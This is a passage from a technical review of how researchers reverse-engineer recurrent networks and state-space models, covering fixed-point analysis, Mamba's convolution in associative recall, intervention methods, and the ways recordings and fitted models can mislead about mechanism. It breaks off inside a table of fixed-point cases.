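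Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then removed the part of the state along these two directions at every step. The network could no longer handle negation and emphasis properly, and its accuracy fell significantly. Removing randomly chosen directions had a negligible effect. This shows that the network uses the two directions. The 2019 study had not shown the same for the line itself.

They also added the proposed mechanism to a bag-of-words classifier, so that modifying words had a decaying effect on later words. With this mechanism and extra weights for the start and end of a review, the classifier's accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent, close to the GRU's 95.84.

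The two modifier directions don't appear in the usual plot of the network's states, which shows only the two directions with the most variance. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, found something similar in a 500-unit network that had to remember two bits. Its fixed points lay almost exactly in a plane, and its state spent most of the time near that plane. But inputs that changed a stored bit drove the state out of the plane, so a summary that kept only the directions with the most variance would have left out how the network switches.

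### From a line to a triangle

With more than two classes, the line becomes a surface or a higher-dimensional shape. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found that the states of a network that sorts texts into three classes filled a roughly flat triangle, with one corner for each class. The network had only two slow directions, although they had expected it to keep three running totals. Adding the same amount of evidence to all three classes doesn't change which is ahead, so the network needs only the two differences between them. In general, $N$ separate classes required $N - 1$ dimensions.

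The researchers could also predict the shape from the training texts alone, by counting how often each word occurs in each class. This makes it less likely that the shape is an artefact of the search for fixed points. But the task doesn't fully determine the shape. A strong penalty on large weights during training (regularisation) can reduce the number of dimensions, and a weak one can increase it.

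### Where fixed points can mislead

The search for fixed points sets the input to zero, but a classifier reads a word at every step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also linearised around the average word and got the same results, but that average was very close to zero, and a single word can be far from it. In general, the set of fixed points may change with the input, as it does for a bistable tanh unit.

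At many of the points, the state also drifts slowly rather than staying fixed. The threshold of $10^{-8}$ allows a typical change of up to 0.0001 per unit at each step. At that speed, a unit would move by less than 0.02 over an average Yelp review but by 1 over 10,000 steps. Aitken and colleagues therefore use "fixed" to mean approximately fixed for about the length of a typical text. This is stable enough for classification, but memory held along the line may still fade.

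Xu and Barak (2020), in *Implementing inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attr-ractors*, point out that training rarely requires a network to hold a value forever, so they expected the relevant slow points to lie between the states a network visits and its exact fixed points. They trained networks controlling an agent in a square arena, some to encode the agent's position and others to encode the last wall it had touched, then let the states settle. The position networks had a smooth surface of slow points, while the wall networks had four separate points, one per wall, where the state moved even more slowly. Untrained networks had no clear slow points. A search that accepted only exact fixed points could have missed the surface that encodes position.

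The search can also find fixed points that play no part in the task. Ceni and colleagues built a four-unit network by hand to remember two bits. It has 25 fixed points, but its activity during the task involves only 12 of them: the four stable states and eight unstable points next to them. Starting the search from states the network visits during the task makes irrelevant points less likely, but the optimisation can still move away from where it started and find them.

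A stable state that looks unnecessary may still matter. One of their trained 500-unit networks had two more stable states than the task needs. It was usually accurate, but at around step 13,200 it settled near one of the extra states and output about (−0.84, −0.40) instead of (−1, −1). The extra state explained this error, which the average score had hidden.

### Choosing a new point at every step

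Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, tackled the mismatch between fixed points found at one input and a network running under changing input. The standard method produces a collection of points but doesn't specify which one to use at each moment of a run. Their method trains an additional network $E$ to choose. It takes the current state and returns an expansion point $e_t$, around which a linear model makes the next step:

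$$e_t = E(s_{t-1}), \quad s_t = e_t + J^{\mathrm{rec}}(e_t)(s_{t-1} - e_t) + J^{\mathrm{inp}}(e_t)(u_t - u^*)$$

Here $s_t$ is the linear model's state, $u_t$ is the actual input, and $u^*$ is the reference input at which $e_t$ should be a fixed point. The researchers train the recurrent network, the linear model and $E$ together, and both models have to do the task. Two penalties keep $e_t$ close to a true fixed point and $s_t$ close to the recurrent network's state.

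They tested the method on remembering three bits and on adding up one of two noisy inputs while ignoring the other. In both tasks, the linear model could run through a whole sequence from its own states. Its error was still much smaller than that of the standard method, which restarted from the true state at every step. This solves the problem of accumulating errors that made the 2019 stand-in fail.

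The method only partly solves the problem of changing input. The expansion point moves as the state moves, but $u^*$ is still zero or a constant signal, such as the instruction specifying which input to add up, so the changing part of the input enters only as a linear correction. The method would therefore work poorly on a network whose behaviour under strong input differs greatly from its behaviour near the expansion points.

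Training the models together can also change the mechanism under study. A GRU trained normally on the three-bit task had stable states at the eight combinations of bits, with unstable points between them. After joint training, the eight main points were only marginally stable, with two or three eigenvalues typically within 0.025 of 1. The same change occurred when joint training started from the weights of a normally trained GRU.

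This change may have replaced persistent memory with fading memory. The sequences were 25 steps long, and an eigenvalue of 0.975 would leave about half of a value after that many steps. Each bit also received a new instruction at two out of three steps on average, so slowly fading memory would have been enough. In the adding task, joint training barely changed the fixed points. Anyone who wants to know how an existing network works would have to make this comparison each time.

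### Memory that exists only under noise

In some networks, the mechanism disappears when the input is removed. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained simple RNNs to imitate hidden Markov models. These models switch randomly between a few hidden states, each with its own output probabilities. The RNNs received random noise at every step and had to produce output sequences with the same statistics as those of the hidden Markov models. The main analyses used networks with 150 units.

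Without input, the network's state always converged to the same fixed point, contrary to the obvious hypothesis that the network has one attractor for each hidden state. Under noise, the state moved around a loop, and stronger noise made the loop larger. In the network that imitated a two-state model, the loop had two slow regions with different output probabilities. The state lingered in one region, crossed quickly to the other, and later returned. Linearising around the fixed point would have revealed little about the loop or its slow regions.

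Torre and colleagues traced the crossings to two groups of three units, which they call kick neurons, with each group responsible for crossings in one direction. The units use ReLU, so the kick neurons output zero in the slow region, where their total input is strongly negative. The input approaches zero near the exit and becomes positive during the crossing. Units within a group excite one another and inhibit the other group.

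Two larger populations, comprising about 70 units, accumulate the incoming noise and drive the kick neurons. In the proposed mechanism, noise builds up in one population until it pushes the matching kick neurons past their threshold, and these neurons then move the state to the other region.

To test this, the researchers changed parts of the two-state network and compared its path with that of the intact network, using the same starting states and noise. Silencing the kick neurons or cutting off the noise to the population that drives them kept the state in its current region. Doubling either the kick neurons' activity or the noise that drives them made the state overshoot the other region. The network continued to switch when the researchers manipulated units outside the noise-accumulating populations.

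These interventions are good evidence that switching depends on both parts of the proposed circuit. The control also makes it unlikely that just any loss of noise would have stopped the crossings. But it doesn't show how unusual the kick neurons are. Showing that would require silencing many other groups of three units. For networks that imitate more complicated models, the evidence is mainly similar activity and connections.

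The doubling experiment also can't show that the kick neurons start a crossing. Their output in the slow region is zero, so doubling it changes nothing until they become active. A more direct test would add enough input to push one group past its threshold at a chosen step. If the mechanism is right, the state should leave the slow region at that step, well before the noise would have driven it out.

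## A recall task on which interventions relocated the mechanism: Mamba and its short convolution

The work on stable states and kick neurons looked for the mechanism in a network's recurrent state. In Mamba, a recurrent architecture for language models, an important step of a memory task happens before the input reaches that state. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) found this by replacing internal values and measuring the effect on the answer, after a first set of interventions had missed it.

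### A selective state and a short convolution

Mamba is a selective state-space model. Each layer splits its input into channels, and each channel has a small state vector of its own:

$$h_t = a_t \odot h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t, \quad a_t = e^{\Delta_t A}, \quad y_t = C_t^\top h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the channel's input, a single number, and $y_t$ is its output. The vector $B_t$ determines how the input is written into the state, and $C_t$ determines how the state is read. $A$ contains learned negative constants, so the retention factor $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mamba-3* that a larger step size $\Delta_t$ makes the state forget faster and gives the current token more weight. With $A = -1$, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99 per cent of the old state and gives the new input a weight of 0.01, while a step size of 3 keeps 5 per cent and gives the new input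 a weight of 3.

The model is "selective" because it computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from its input at each step, so it can store one word and ignore the next.

Before this recurrence, Mamba applies a short convolution. If $u_t$ is the channel's value before the convolution, then

$$x_t = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_0 u_t + w_1 u_{t-1} + w_2 u_{t-2} + w_3 u_{t-3})$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The four weights are learned during training and then stay the same at every step. The convolution therefore mixes each token with the three before it, and the step size, $B_t$ and $C_t$ all depend on this mixture.

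Only the recurrent state can carry information over long distances, and only the recurrence has input-dependent gates. A natural hypothesis is therefore that the recurrent state alone performs recall, by binding a key to its value and retrieving the value when the key returns, and that the convolution plays a minor role.

### Corrupting a key and restoring it

Associative recall is a simple test of this kind of memory. The network reads a list of key-value pairs, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", followed by one of the keys. If that key is "C", the right answer is "3".

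Arora and colleagues trained small models on lists of 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values. They compared seven architectures at widths from 16 to 256, with a range of learning rates for each. The main experiments used two layers. To find out how a trained model solved the task, they used interchange interventions:

1. Run the model on the original list and save the representations that enter the second layer.
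2. Replace the key "C" in the list with a different key, but leave the query as "C". The model can no longer tell which value belongs to the query, so the probability it gives to "3" falls.
3. Run the corrupted list again, but at one position replace the representation entering the second layer with the one saved from the original run.
4. Measure the probability of "3".

The position where the probability recovers shows how far the first layer has moved the key's information. If it recovers at the key, the first layer has not moved the information, and the second layer does the rest of the recall. If it recovers at the value, the first layer has attached the key to the value and the second layer looks up the pair, a two-step method called induction. If it recovers at the query, the first layer has already brought the necessary information there.

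The table shows the percentage probability of the correct answer for the four most successful architectures at width 256. The Based architecture alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention.

| Architecture | Original list | Corrupted key | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
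| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Attention and Based use induction. Mamba and DeltaNet do not seem to, because restoring the value's position has almost no effect, while restoring the query's position recovers the full probability. Arora and colleagues called this direct retrieval. At width 32, Mamba also used a single layer, but it was the second. Restoring the key raised its probability from 3.2 to 70.9 per cent.

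A one-layer Mamba reached 96.25 per cent accuracy at width 256, compared with 91.25 per cent for two layers, so one layer is enough for the whole task. This counts against another possible explanation of the recovery at the query, that the first layer supplies only a pointer, which the second layer turns into an answer.

One layer both binds and retrieves. These results fit well with the natural hypothesis that its recurrent state is responsible for both, but they don't establish it.

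### Inside the layer

Arora and colleagues then trained Mamba with shorter convolutions. It learned the task when the convolution covered at least two tokens, but failed almost completely when the convolution covered only one or was removed. A convolution of width one can't combine neighbouring tokens, so the result suggested that Mamba needs the convolution to connect each key with its value.

To see what the convolution does in a trained model, they repeated the restoration inside the layer, on the convolution's output. Ten of their Mamba models performed well enough for this test, and in nine of them the key's information was at the next key, one position after the value. In the example, information about "C" reaches the position of "F", where the convolution covers "2 C 3 F" and can combine "C" with "3". In the tenth model, the second layer's convolution moved the key's information to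 the value, as in ordinary induction.

Mamba therefore does bind keys to values before retrieving the values, but it does both within one layer. The first set of interventions replaced representations only between layers, so it couldn't separate the two steps. By the time the second layer begins, the first layer's recurrent state has already used the key-value pair and passed the result to the query.

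The recurrent state is still essential. The convolution reaches back only three tokens per layer, and most of the 32 pairs are much further from the query than that. The state must therefore store the pairs and match them with the query, although the paper describes the state's role as retrieval only.

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, show how this could work with a convolution of width two. At each value $v_n$, the convolution supplies the preceding key $k_n$, and the state adds their product to a running sum. Multiplying the sum by the query $q$ gives

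$$H q = \sum_n v_n\,(k_n^\top q)$$

If the keys are nearly orthogonal, only the matching pair contributes much, and the result is close to that pair's value. In a simplified linear Mamba trained on recall, the learned weights had almost exactly the structure this circuit requires. Translating the state back into the vocabulary also recovered the key-value table.

Here the binding happens at the value, whereas in the nine models it happened at the next key. The convolution's width may explain this. At "F", a convolution of width two covers only "3 F", so it can't combine "C" with "3" there.

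### Whether Mamba needs the convolution

A layer with neither decay nor a convolution can't solve the task because its state is a sum with one term for each token, so "A 2 C 3" and "A 3 C 2" produce the same state. With a convolution of width two, the terms depend on neighbouring pairs, so the two lists produce different states. Koren and colleagues found that their simplified model failed completely without its convolution, as expected for a model without decay.

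A full Mamba layer has decay, which makes the state sensitive to order. If the token "3" has a retention factor of 0.9 and "2" has one of 0.5, the trace that "C" left in the state shrinks to 90 per cent when "3" follows and to 50 per cent when "2" follows. In principle, the size of the trace records which value came after "C", although every later token shrinks it further.

Mamba can learn recall without a convolution, despite the failure in Arora and colleagues' experiment. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, trained a one-layer Mamba on a version of the task with several queries per list. With carefully tuned learning rates, it scored 99 per cent with the convolution and 98 per cent without it. They found that Mamba learns recall only within a narrow range of learning rates, so a coarse search can make a learnable task look impossible.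 Arora and colleagues also tried many learning rates, but their lists had a single query each, which gives the model less to learn from per list. The difference in learning rates or in the number of queries might explain the conflicting results.

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested the convolution in very small one-layer networks with equal amounts of recurrent state. On lists of 32 pairs, adding a convolution raised the recall of a Mamba-2 layer from 0.15 to 0.59 and that of a Gated DeltaNet layer from 0.52 to 0.98. With a tuned learning rate, the Gated DeltaNet layer reached 0.87 without a convolution, but the Mamba-2 layer never exceeded 0.17. Mamba-2 uses one retention factor for a whole head, while the original Mamba uses different factors for different components of the state. This may give the original more ways to bind through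 decay, which would help reconcile Mamba-2's low score with Okpekpe and Orvieto's 98 per cent.

### A different mechanism when the convolution is gone

Related words in ordinary text are often not next to each other, so Arora and colleagues designed a second task, Associative Treecall, in which a random grammar generates a sequence with a hidden tree structure. Each grammar rule produces a group of symbols, the last of which is the "parent" of the others. The model is given a symbol as a query and has to output its parent. The distance between the two varies, so a fixed rule such as "look one token back" doesn't work.

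With its usual convolution, Mamba solved this task in a single layer, much as it had solved the first. Without the convolution, it still learned the task, though somewhat less well. At width 256 it scored 93.4 per cent, slightly above Based's 92.2 per cent. The interventions now restored the answer mainly at the value's position. Mamba had switched to two-layer induction, the method that attention uses.

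In a Mamba without the convolution, only the recurrent state passes information between tokens, so the first layer must use it to bring the key to the value. The natural hypothesis, that the state both binds the key to the value and retrieves the value, is correct for this network, but it was wrong for nearly all the normal networks on the simple recall task.

Removing the convolution led training to a different solution, though someone looking only at the tree task scores might conclude that the convolution hardly matters. Anyone who studied only the network without a convolution would describe a mechanism that the normal network doesn't use.

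The result also makes the failure on simple recall look more like a problem of learning than of capacity. Two-layer induction was available there too, but training didn't produce it. The simple task may have been so much harder to learn because it has 8,192 symbols, while the tree task has only 20.

### What a recording would have shown

A recording of Mamba's retention factors and step sizes shows the position of each write, but what the model writes there may come from any of four tokens. Suppose the step size rose sharply at "F" while the model read "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C". Without other evidence, we would probably conclude that the model was storing "F", but a network like the nine above could be storing the pair "C 3".

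Recording the convolution's weights wouldn't help either, because they don't change over time. A plot of the quantities that do change would leave out the convolution, which does the binding.

The retention factors would still show whether the state could hold a pair for long enough, but not which component formed the pair.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, ran into this problem in a language model with 370 million parameters. In each short text, three named people go somewhere and two of them then give something to the third, whose name the model had to supply. Earlier tests had pointed to layer 39 of the model's 48. They plotted the step size in this layer but learned little from it.

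They also compared what each token added to the layer's state with the state at other steps. The contributions that stood out came one token after each name. Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution could have shifted the names. To find out which, they replaced the convolution's separate inputs from the current token and from earlier ones. The effect came from the input for the previous token, so the convolution caused the shift.

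They then tested whether the model used the shifted representations. At the position after a name, they subtracted the average representation of that name and added the average for another. The model then preferred the new name as its answer in more than 95 per cent of cases.

### Recall in larger language models

Arora and colleagues trained small models on only one artificial task. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's experiment shows that a convolution can also move important information in a model trained on ordinary text, but it does not show that the convolution binds keys to values there.

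Other evidence suggests that large models spread retrieval over several layers. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) describes a two-stage process in which one head condenses a segment of text, such as an answer option, into a single token, and a head in a later layer retrieves the relevant information from these summaries. The process occurs in transformers and, less sharply, in state-space models. It resembles the two-layer induction that Mamba without a convolution used on the tree task.

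Large models can also do without the usual short convolution. Lahoti and colleagues removed it from Mamba-3, which they trained at up to 1.5 billion parameters, and changed the recurrence so that each step writes a weighted sum of the current and previous tokens' contributions. They describe this as a convolution of width two inside the recurrence. But this sum doesn't combine a key from one token with a value from the other, so it is not an obvious substitute for the binding step. Mamba-3 may bind across layers instead. Restoring a corrupted key at different positions and depths would test this.

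The gates can also determine whether recall succeeds. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) tested two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by giving them a name and then a long phone book in which to find that person's number. The models often failed, even though the prompt identified the entry to remember from the start. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

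Recordings showed that the word also widened the gap in step size between the right number's digits and those of other numbers. To test whether this affected the answer, the researchers copied the step sizes for the right number's ten digits from the run with the word into the run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked phone books, and the reverse swap lowered it to the level of the unmarked ones. The swaps established that these step sizes controlled the answer, which the recordings had only suggested.

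In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off attention in three hybrid models, which combine recurrent and attention layers, and retrieval accuracy fell to zero. They conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention. The experiment shows that these models need attention for retrieval, but attention may in turn depend on what the recurrent layers provide.

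In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) found such a contribution by swapping internal values between stories. In one type of story, a ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the garden, and the model has to say where the ball is. It must first work out the key "Alice" and then use it to find "garden". In four hybrids, replacing the outputs of selected recurrent layers with those from a story with a different key partly redirected the search to the new key's location. The recurrent layers therefore carried the key to the attention layer that used it.

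They also replaced a fact in the memory of recurrent layers after the last attention layer. In some hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the answer matching the new fact by 1.3 to 2.7, but three of the seven they tested showed no such effect. So in some of these models the recurrent state also retrieves facts, although attention does most of the retrieval.

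## What recordings of internal state cannot settle

A recording of Mamba's gates would not have shown the convolution that binds keys to values. Even a recording of the right component can mislead, because different mechanisms can produce the same recording. Ablations and swaps rule out many of the alternatives, but they also have limitations.

### Two levels of activity without two stable states

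If a unit's values cluster around two levels, it is natural to infer that the unit has two stable states and stores a bit. This assumes that nothing outside the unit puts it at those levels. Two tanh units show how the assumption can fail:

$$h^{(1)}_t = \tanh(2h^{(1)}_{t-1} + u_t), \quad h^{(2)}_t = \tanh(2h^{(1)}_{t-1} + u_t)$$

Suppose one unit in a recurrent network stores a bit by feeding back on itself, and a second unit has no feedback but copies the first unit's update. If they start at the same value, they stay equal at every step, so no recording of their values can show which one stores the bit. An intervention can show this, because reversing the sign of the second unit has no effect on the next step, while reversing the first permanently switches both. Ablation is less reliable. If the output layer reads only the second unit, removing that unit destroys the answer even though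 it stores nothing.

Naudin (2022), in *Biological emergent properties in non-spiking neural networks*, found the same thing in a model of two neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Many of this worm's neurons don't fire spikes, and their voltage $V$ varies smoothly. Naudin describes each neuron by

$$\tau\frac{dV}{dt} = -f(V) + I$$

where $I$ is the current entering the neuron and $f$ is a cubic function fitted to measurements. If $f$ only rises, as in the neuron RIM, there is one resting voltage for every current. If it rises, falls and rises again, as in the neuron AFD, there are two stable voltages for some currents.

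When Naudin connected AFD to RIM, RIM's voltages clustered around two levels. Naudin then treated AFD's voltage as a fixed input and found that RIM had exactly one resting voltage for every value of that input. RIM was therefore not bistable, even though its activity was bimodal.

Even AFD had only one stable voltage at each current injected in this simulation. It has two only for currents between 2.62 and 3.12 picoamperes, and Naudin injected currents from −15 to 35 picoamperes in steps of 5, none of which falls in that range. Low currents put AFD at its lower level and high currents at its upper level, and RIM followed. Clustered hidden values, suggested earlier as a sign of two-state storage in the denoising network, would therefore need a further check.

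Naudin's method is a good check and is easy to apply to an artificial network by holding a unit's inputs fixed and counting its resting states. However, it tests only one unit at a time. Two units without self-feedback that excite each other with a weight of 2 can store a bit together, even though each has a single resting state when the other is held fixed.

### Networks that behave alike and differ inside

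It is also tempting to infer a mechanism from success at a task, on the assumption that only one mechanism could produce it. Suppose a network receives a number at step 1 and must output it at step 4. One solution is a single unit that keeps the number. Another is a chain in which each unit passes twice its value to the next. For an input of 1, with an input weight of 0.125 into the chain, the values are:

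| Step | Persistent unit | Chain unit 1 | Chain unit 2 | Chain unit 3 | Chain unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both give the right answer at step 4. The chain accounts for only a third of the total squared activity, and three quarters of that is in unit 4. But unit 1 is the important unit at step 1. An error of 0.1 there changes the answer by 0.8, while the same error in unit 4 does not change it.

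Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied this choice in linear networks that had to reproduce a number after a fixed delay. They searched for networks with small weights, low activity or a compromise between the two. Networks with small weights tended to use a single persistent direction, much like a line attractor, while those with low activity tended to be chain-like and amplify the signal over many directions. In these networks, the most active directions were not those with the most influence on the output. The activity also looked low-dimensional throughout, so a plot of its main directions would reveal little of the chain.

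Chains of this kind may be rare in ordinary practice, because gradient descent from small starting weights leads to the persistent solution. But training can be steered towards other solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that penalises a new network when a linear model can predict its activity from that of earlier networks. On every task tested, the resulting networks used no fixed-point attractors or slow manifolds, and kept the information in directions that changed over time. Some also performed better than usual under difficult conditions outside the training range.

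Ordinary training also produces some variety. For *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 RNNs on four tasks: remembering bits, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating sine waves and keeping track of a position. Each condition had 50 networks with different random starting weights, all trained to the same error threshold. To compare two networks, they fitted a linear rule to each network's successive states and measured how far apart the rules were after rotating them into the closest possible alignment.

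They also split each network's runs into two halves and compared the halves, to find how large this distance would be for two recordings of the same network. For the simplest bit-memory task, the 95 per cent interval was 0.011 to 0.013. Distances between different networks were on average about ten times as large as these same-network distances, so the networks did differ. On harder tasks, the networks' dynamics were more alike but their weights were further apart. Larger networks were more alike in both dynamics and weights, and also in their errors on trials of twice the usual length.

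The distance between two networks doesn't show whether they use different kinds of mechanism. Huang and colleagues describe the bit-memory networks as having one fixed point for each combination of bits, so much of the variation may lie in how the networks implement the same mechanism. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) is more informative because it reduces each network's dynamics to a small graph and uses the graphs to sort the solutions to a task into a handful of types. For a network of two neurons, it could trace the type back to the starting weights.

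The best reply is to repeat the analysis on many networks. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for one task and one training objective, but the relative independence of the units behind one rhythm largely persisted across runs. Of the 20 Italian language models described earlier, 19 shared a gate pattern in their most important unit. Variation between networks limits how far a claim about one network extends to others, but it doesn't undermine the claim about that network.

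### Models fitted to some of the units

Neuroscientists can usually record only a small fraction of a circuit's neurons. They often train a model to reproduce the recorded activity and then look for attractors in the model. This assumes that a model that reproduces the recorded activity also uses the circuit's mechanism.

In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested this on two simulated circuits with known mechanisms. Both circuits added up an input over time, one with a line attractor and the other with a feedforward chain. They fitted a linear model with five internal dimensions to the activity of 5 per cent of each circuit's neurons. Both models reproduced the activity very well, and both appeared to have a line attractor. In each model, the slowest time constant was more than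 64 times the next slowest, and earlier studies had accepted a factor of 2 as a sign of a line attractor. But the real chain has no line attractor, because all the eigenvalues of its recurrent weights are zero.

The error arises because a chain needs more stages to hold a memory for longer, and a model with five dimensions can't have enough of them. It can reproduce a long memory only with a direction along which activity decays very slowly. For noise-driven linear networks, Qian and colleagues prove that if the number of observed neurons stays fixed while the chain grows, the fitted model's largest eigenvalue approaches 1 and the others approach 0. A fitted model also correctly recovers a real line attractor, so finding a line attractor in the fit does little to distinguish the two mechanisms.

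Nonlinear models had similar problems. Four fitting methods all produced attractors that the original circuit did not have, including repeating cycles. Adding hidden units to stand in for the missing neurons did not fix this. The researchers recommend disturbing the circuit's activity directly.

Knowing part of the wiring can help too. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes a search for models of a simulated zebrafish circuit in which one group of neurons depends on input from another. The best unconstrained model replaced this input with feedback inside the receiving group, in effect using memory in place of sensory input. A second search used a list of the connections that existed between the groups, without their strengths. The resulting model recovered the signs and relative sizes of the connections and relaxed correctly after a disturbance.

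None of this undermines the evidence for line attractors in sentiment classifiers, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues linearised the trained networks' own update rules. A researcher can record every unit of an artificial network, but keeping only the two or three directions with the most activity brings part of the problem back.

### Patterns that do not depend on training

A pattern is weak evidence of a learned mechanism if it also appears in a network that can't do the task. An untrained control tests for this by repeating the whole analysis on the same architecture with random weights. The control matters for the bistable cells because about half their units count as bistable before training.

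A shuffled control keeps the recorded values but breaks their link with whatever they are supposed to track. For example, a researcher might pair each sequence's recording with the stored items from another sequence. A quantity that drifts upwards during every sequence will correlate with the number of items stored so far about equally well before and after the shuffle. Huang and colleagues' comparison of two halves of one network's runs has the related purpose of showing how large a difference the measure gives when there is no real difference. They also checked their measure of weight differences by randomly renumbering each network's units, which correctly gave a distance of zero from the original.

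*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) applied an untrained control to interventions. It studied a method for finding the variables of a proposed algorithm inside a network. For each interchange intervention, the method passes the hidden state through an invertible function, called an alignment map, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and converts the result back. The map allows a variable to be spread over many units. Gradient descent adjusts the map to make the network's answers after a swap match those of the algorithm after the corresponding swap. The share of matches on test examples is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

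The networks were transformers with 31 to 410 million parameters, and their task was to name the person who receives something in a short text. Flexible non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy in models with random weights. They also fitted the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task, though less well. The accuracy of linear maps followed the largest model's skill more closely during training and neared 100 per cent only at the end. In a separate experiment with a small classifier, flexible maps exceeded 80 per cent accuracy before the classifier had any training.

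These networks were not recurrent, but the same method could apply to a recurrent state. Without the untrained control, a perfect score would have looked like proof that the model had learned the algorithm.

A pattern that exists before training may still matter afterwards. Networks can learn by using random features they already have, with relatively little change to their weights. For example, a unit that is bistable by chance can become useful once the output layer reads it. Finding the pattern in an untrained network therefore shows only that training did not create it.

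### Why a flexible map can fit almost any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues also prove a general result. It concerns causal abstraction, the idea that an algorithm describes a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. With no restriction on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list is infinite, as with texts.
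2. Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
3. In every layer, there is some hidden state that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to match the order in which the algorithm computes its variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The swaps must also use values that real inputs can produce. The second and third assumptions explain most of the result. If every input leaves a distinct trace, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input and compute the algorithm's variable from it. After a swap, the map can return a hidden state that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires, so the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

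The theorem shows that such a map exists, not that training will find it from limited data. The learned maps failed when the names in the test texts did not occur in the training texts. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a useful safeguard. Restricting the map to linear functions is another, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues lean towards that assumption for their language model but say they can't justify it formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself.

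The result does not count against interventions that use no learned map, such as swapping the values of particular units. It also does not cover every recurrent network. If each time step counts as a layer, the second assumption fails for a network made only of the two-valued memory units described earlier. Such a network has finitely many states but unlimited possible input sequences, so many sequences must leave it in the same state.

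### Removing parts and forcing values

Simpler interventions can mislead because the remaining units continue to interact. Suppose two units follow the same rule and hold a bit together:

$$h^{(1)}_t = h^{(2)}_t = \tanh(h^{(1)}_{t-1} + h^{(2)}_{t-1})$$

Both settle at 0.9575 or both at −0.9575. Three ways of testing the second unit give three different results:

- Setting it to zero for one step has no lasting effect. Both units fall to 0.74 and then climb back, because the first unit restores the second.
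- Keeping it at zero reduces the first unit to about 0.12 after 100 steps, since half of the feedback is gone.
- Giving it the value from a run with the opposite bit makes the two units cancel. Both go to zero, an unstable balance that the network never reaches in normal operation.

The brief ablation would suggest that the second unit is unnecessary, while the lasting ablation would suggest that it is essential. Swapping the second unit alone gives it a value it often takes, but never in combination with the first unit's value. Restricting each unit to its natural values is therefore not enough when units normally vary together. Swapping both units at once gives the clean result that the network holds the other bit.

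The effects of a removal may not carry over to another network either. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) reports on 64-unit networks, three trained for each of three tasks. The experiments removed individual couplings between directions of the state. Some removals did little damage, but which ones depended on the task and the trained network, and no coupling was safe to remove in every network.

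Researchers can address these problems by improving their interventions. They can vary how long a removal lasts, remove units in groups, and check whether the altered states resemble ones the network normally enters.

### What the equations add

Many of these difficulties come from working with recordings alone. With an artificial network, the researcher also has the complete update rule and can restart the network from any state. The researcher can use the weights to distinguish the two tanh units whose recordings were identical, and the eigenvalues of the full weight matrix to distinguish a chain from a line attractor, which was not possible with the models fitted to 5 per cent of the neurons.

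For some networks, it is even possible to calculate the fixed points exactly. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, study piecewise-linear networks of the form

$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_{t-1}) + b$$

where $A$ gives each unit's effect on itself, $W$ the effects between units, and $b$ a constant. Once the signs of all the units are known, this rule is linear and has a fixed point that ordinary algebra can find. If the solution has the signs that were assumed, the fixed point is real. Otherwise it is only an artefact of the assumption.

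Take two units that each keep half their value, receive a constant 1 and subtract the other unit's value when that value is positive. There are four cases:

| Assumed signs | Solution | Signs match? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
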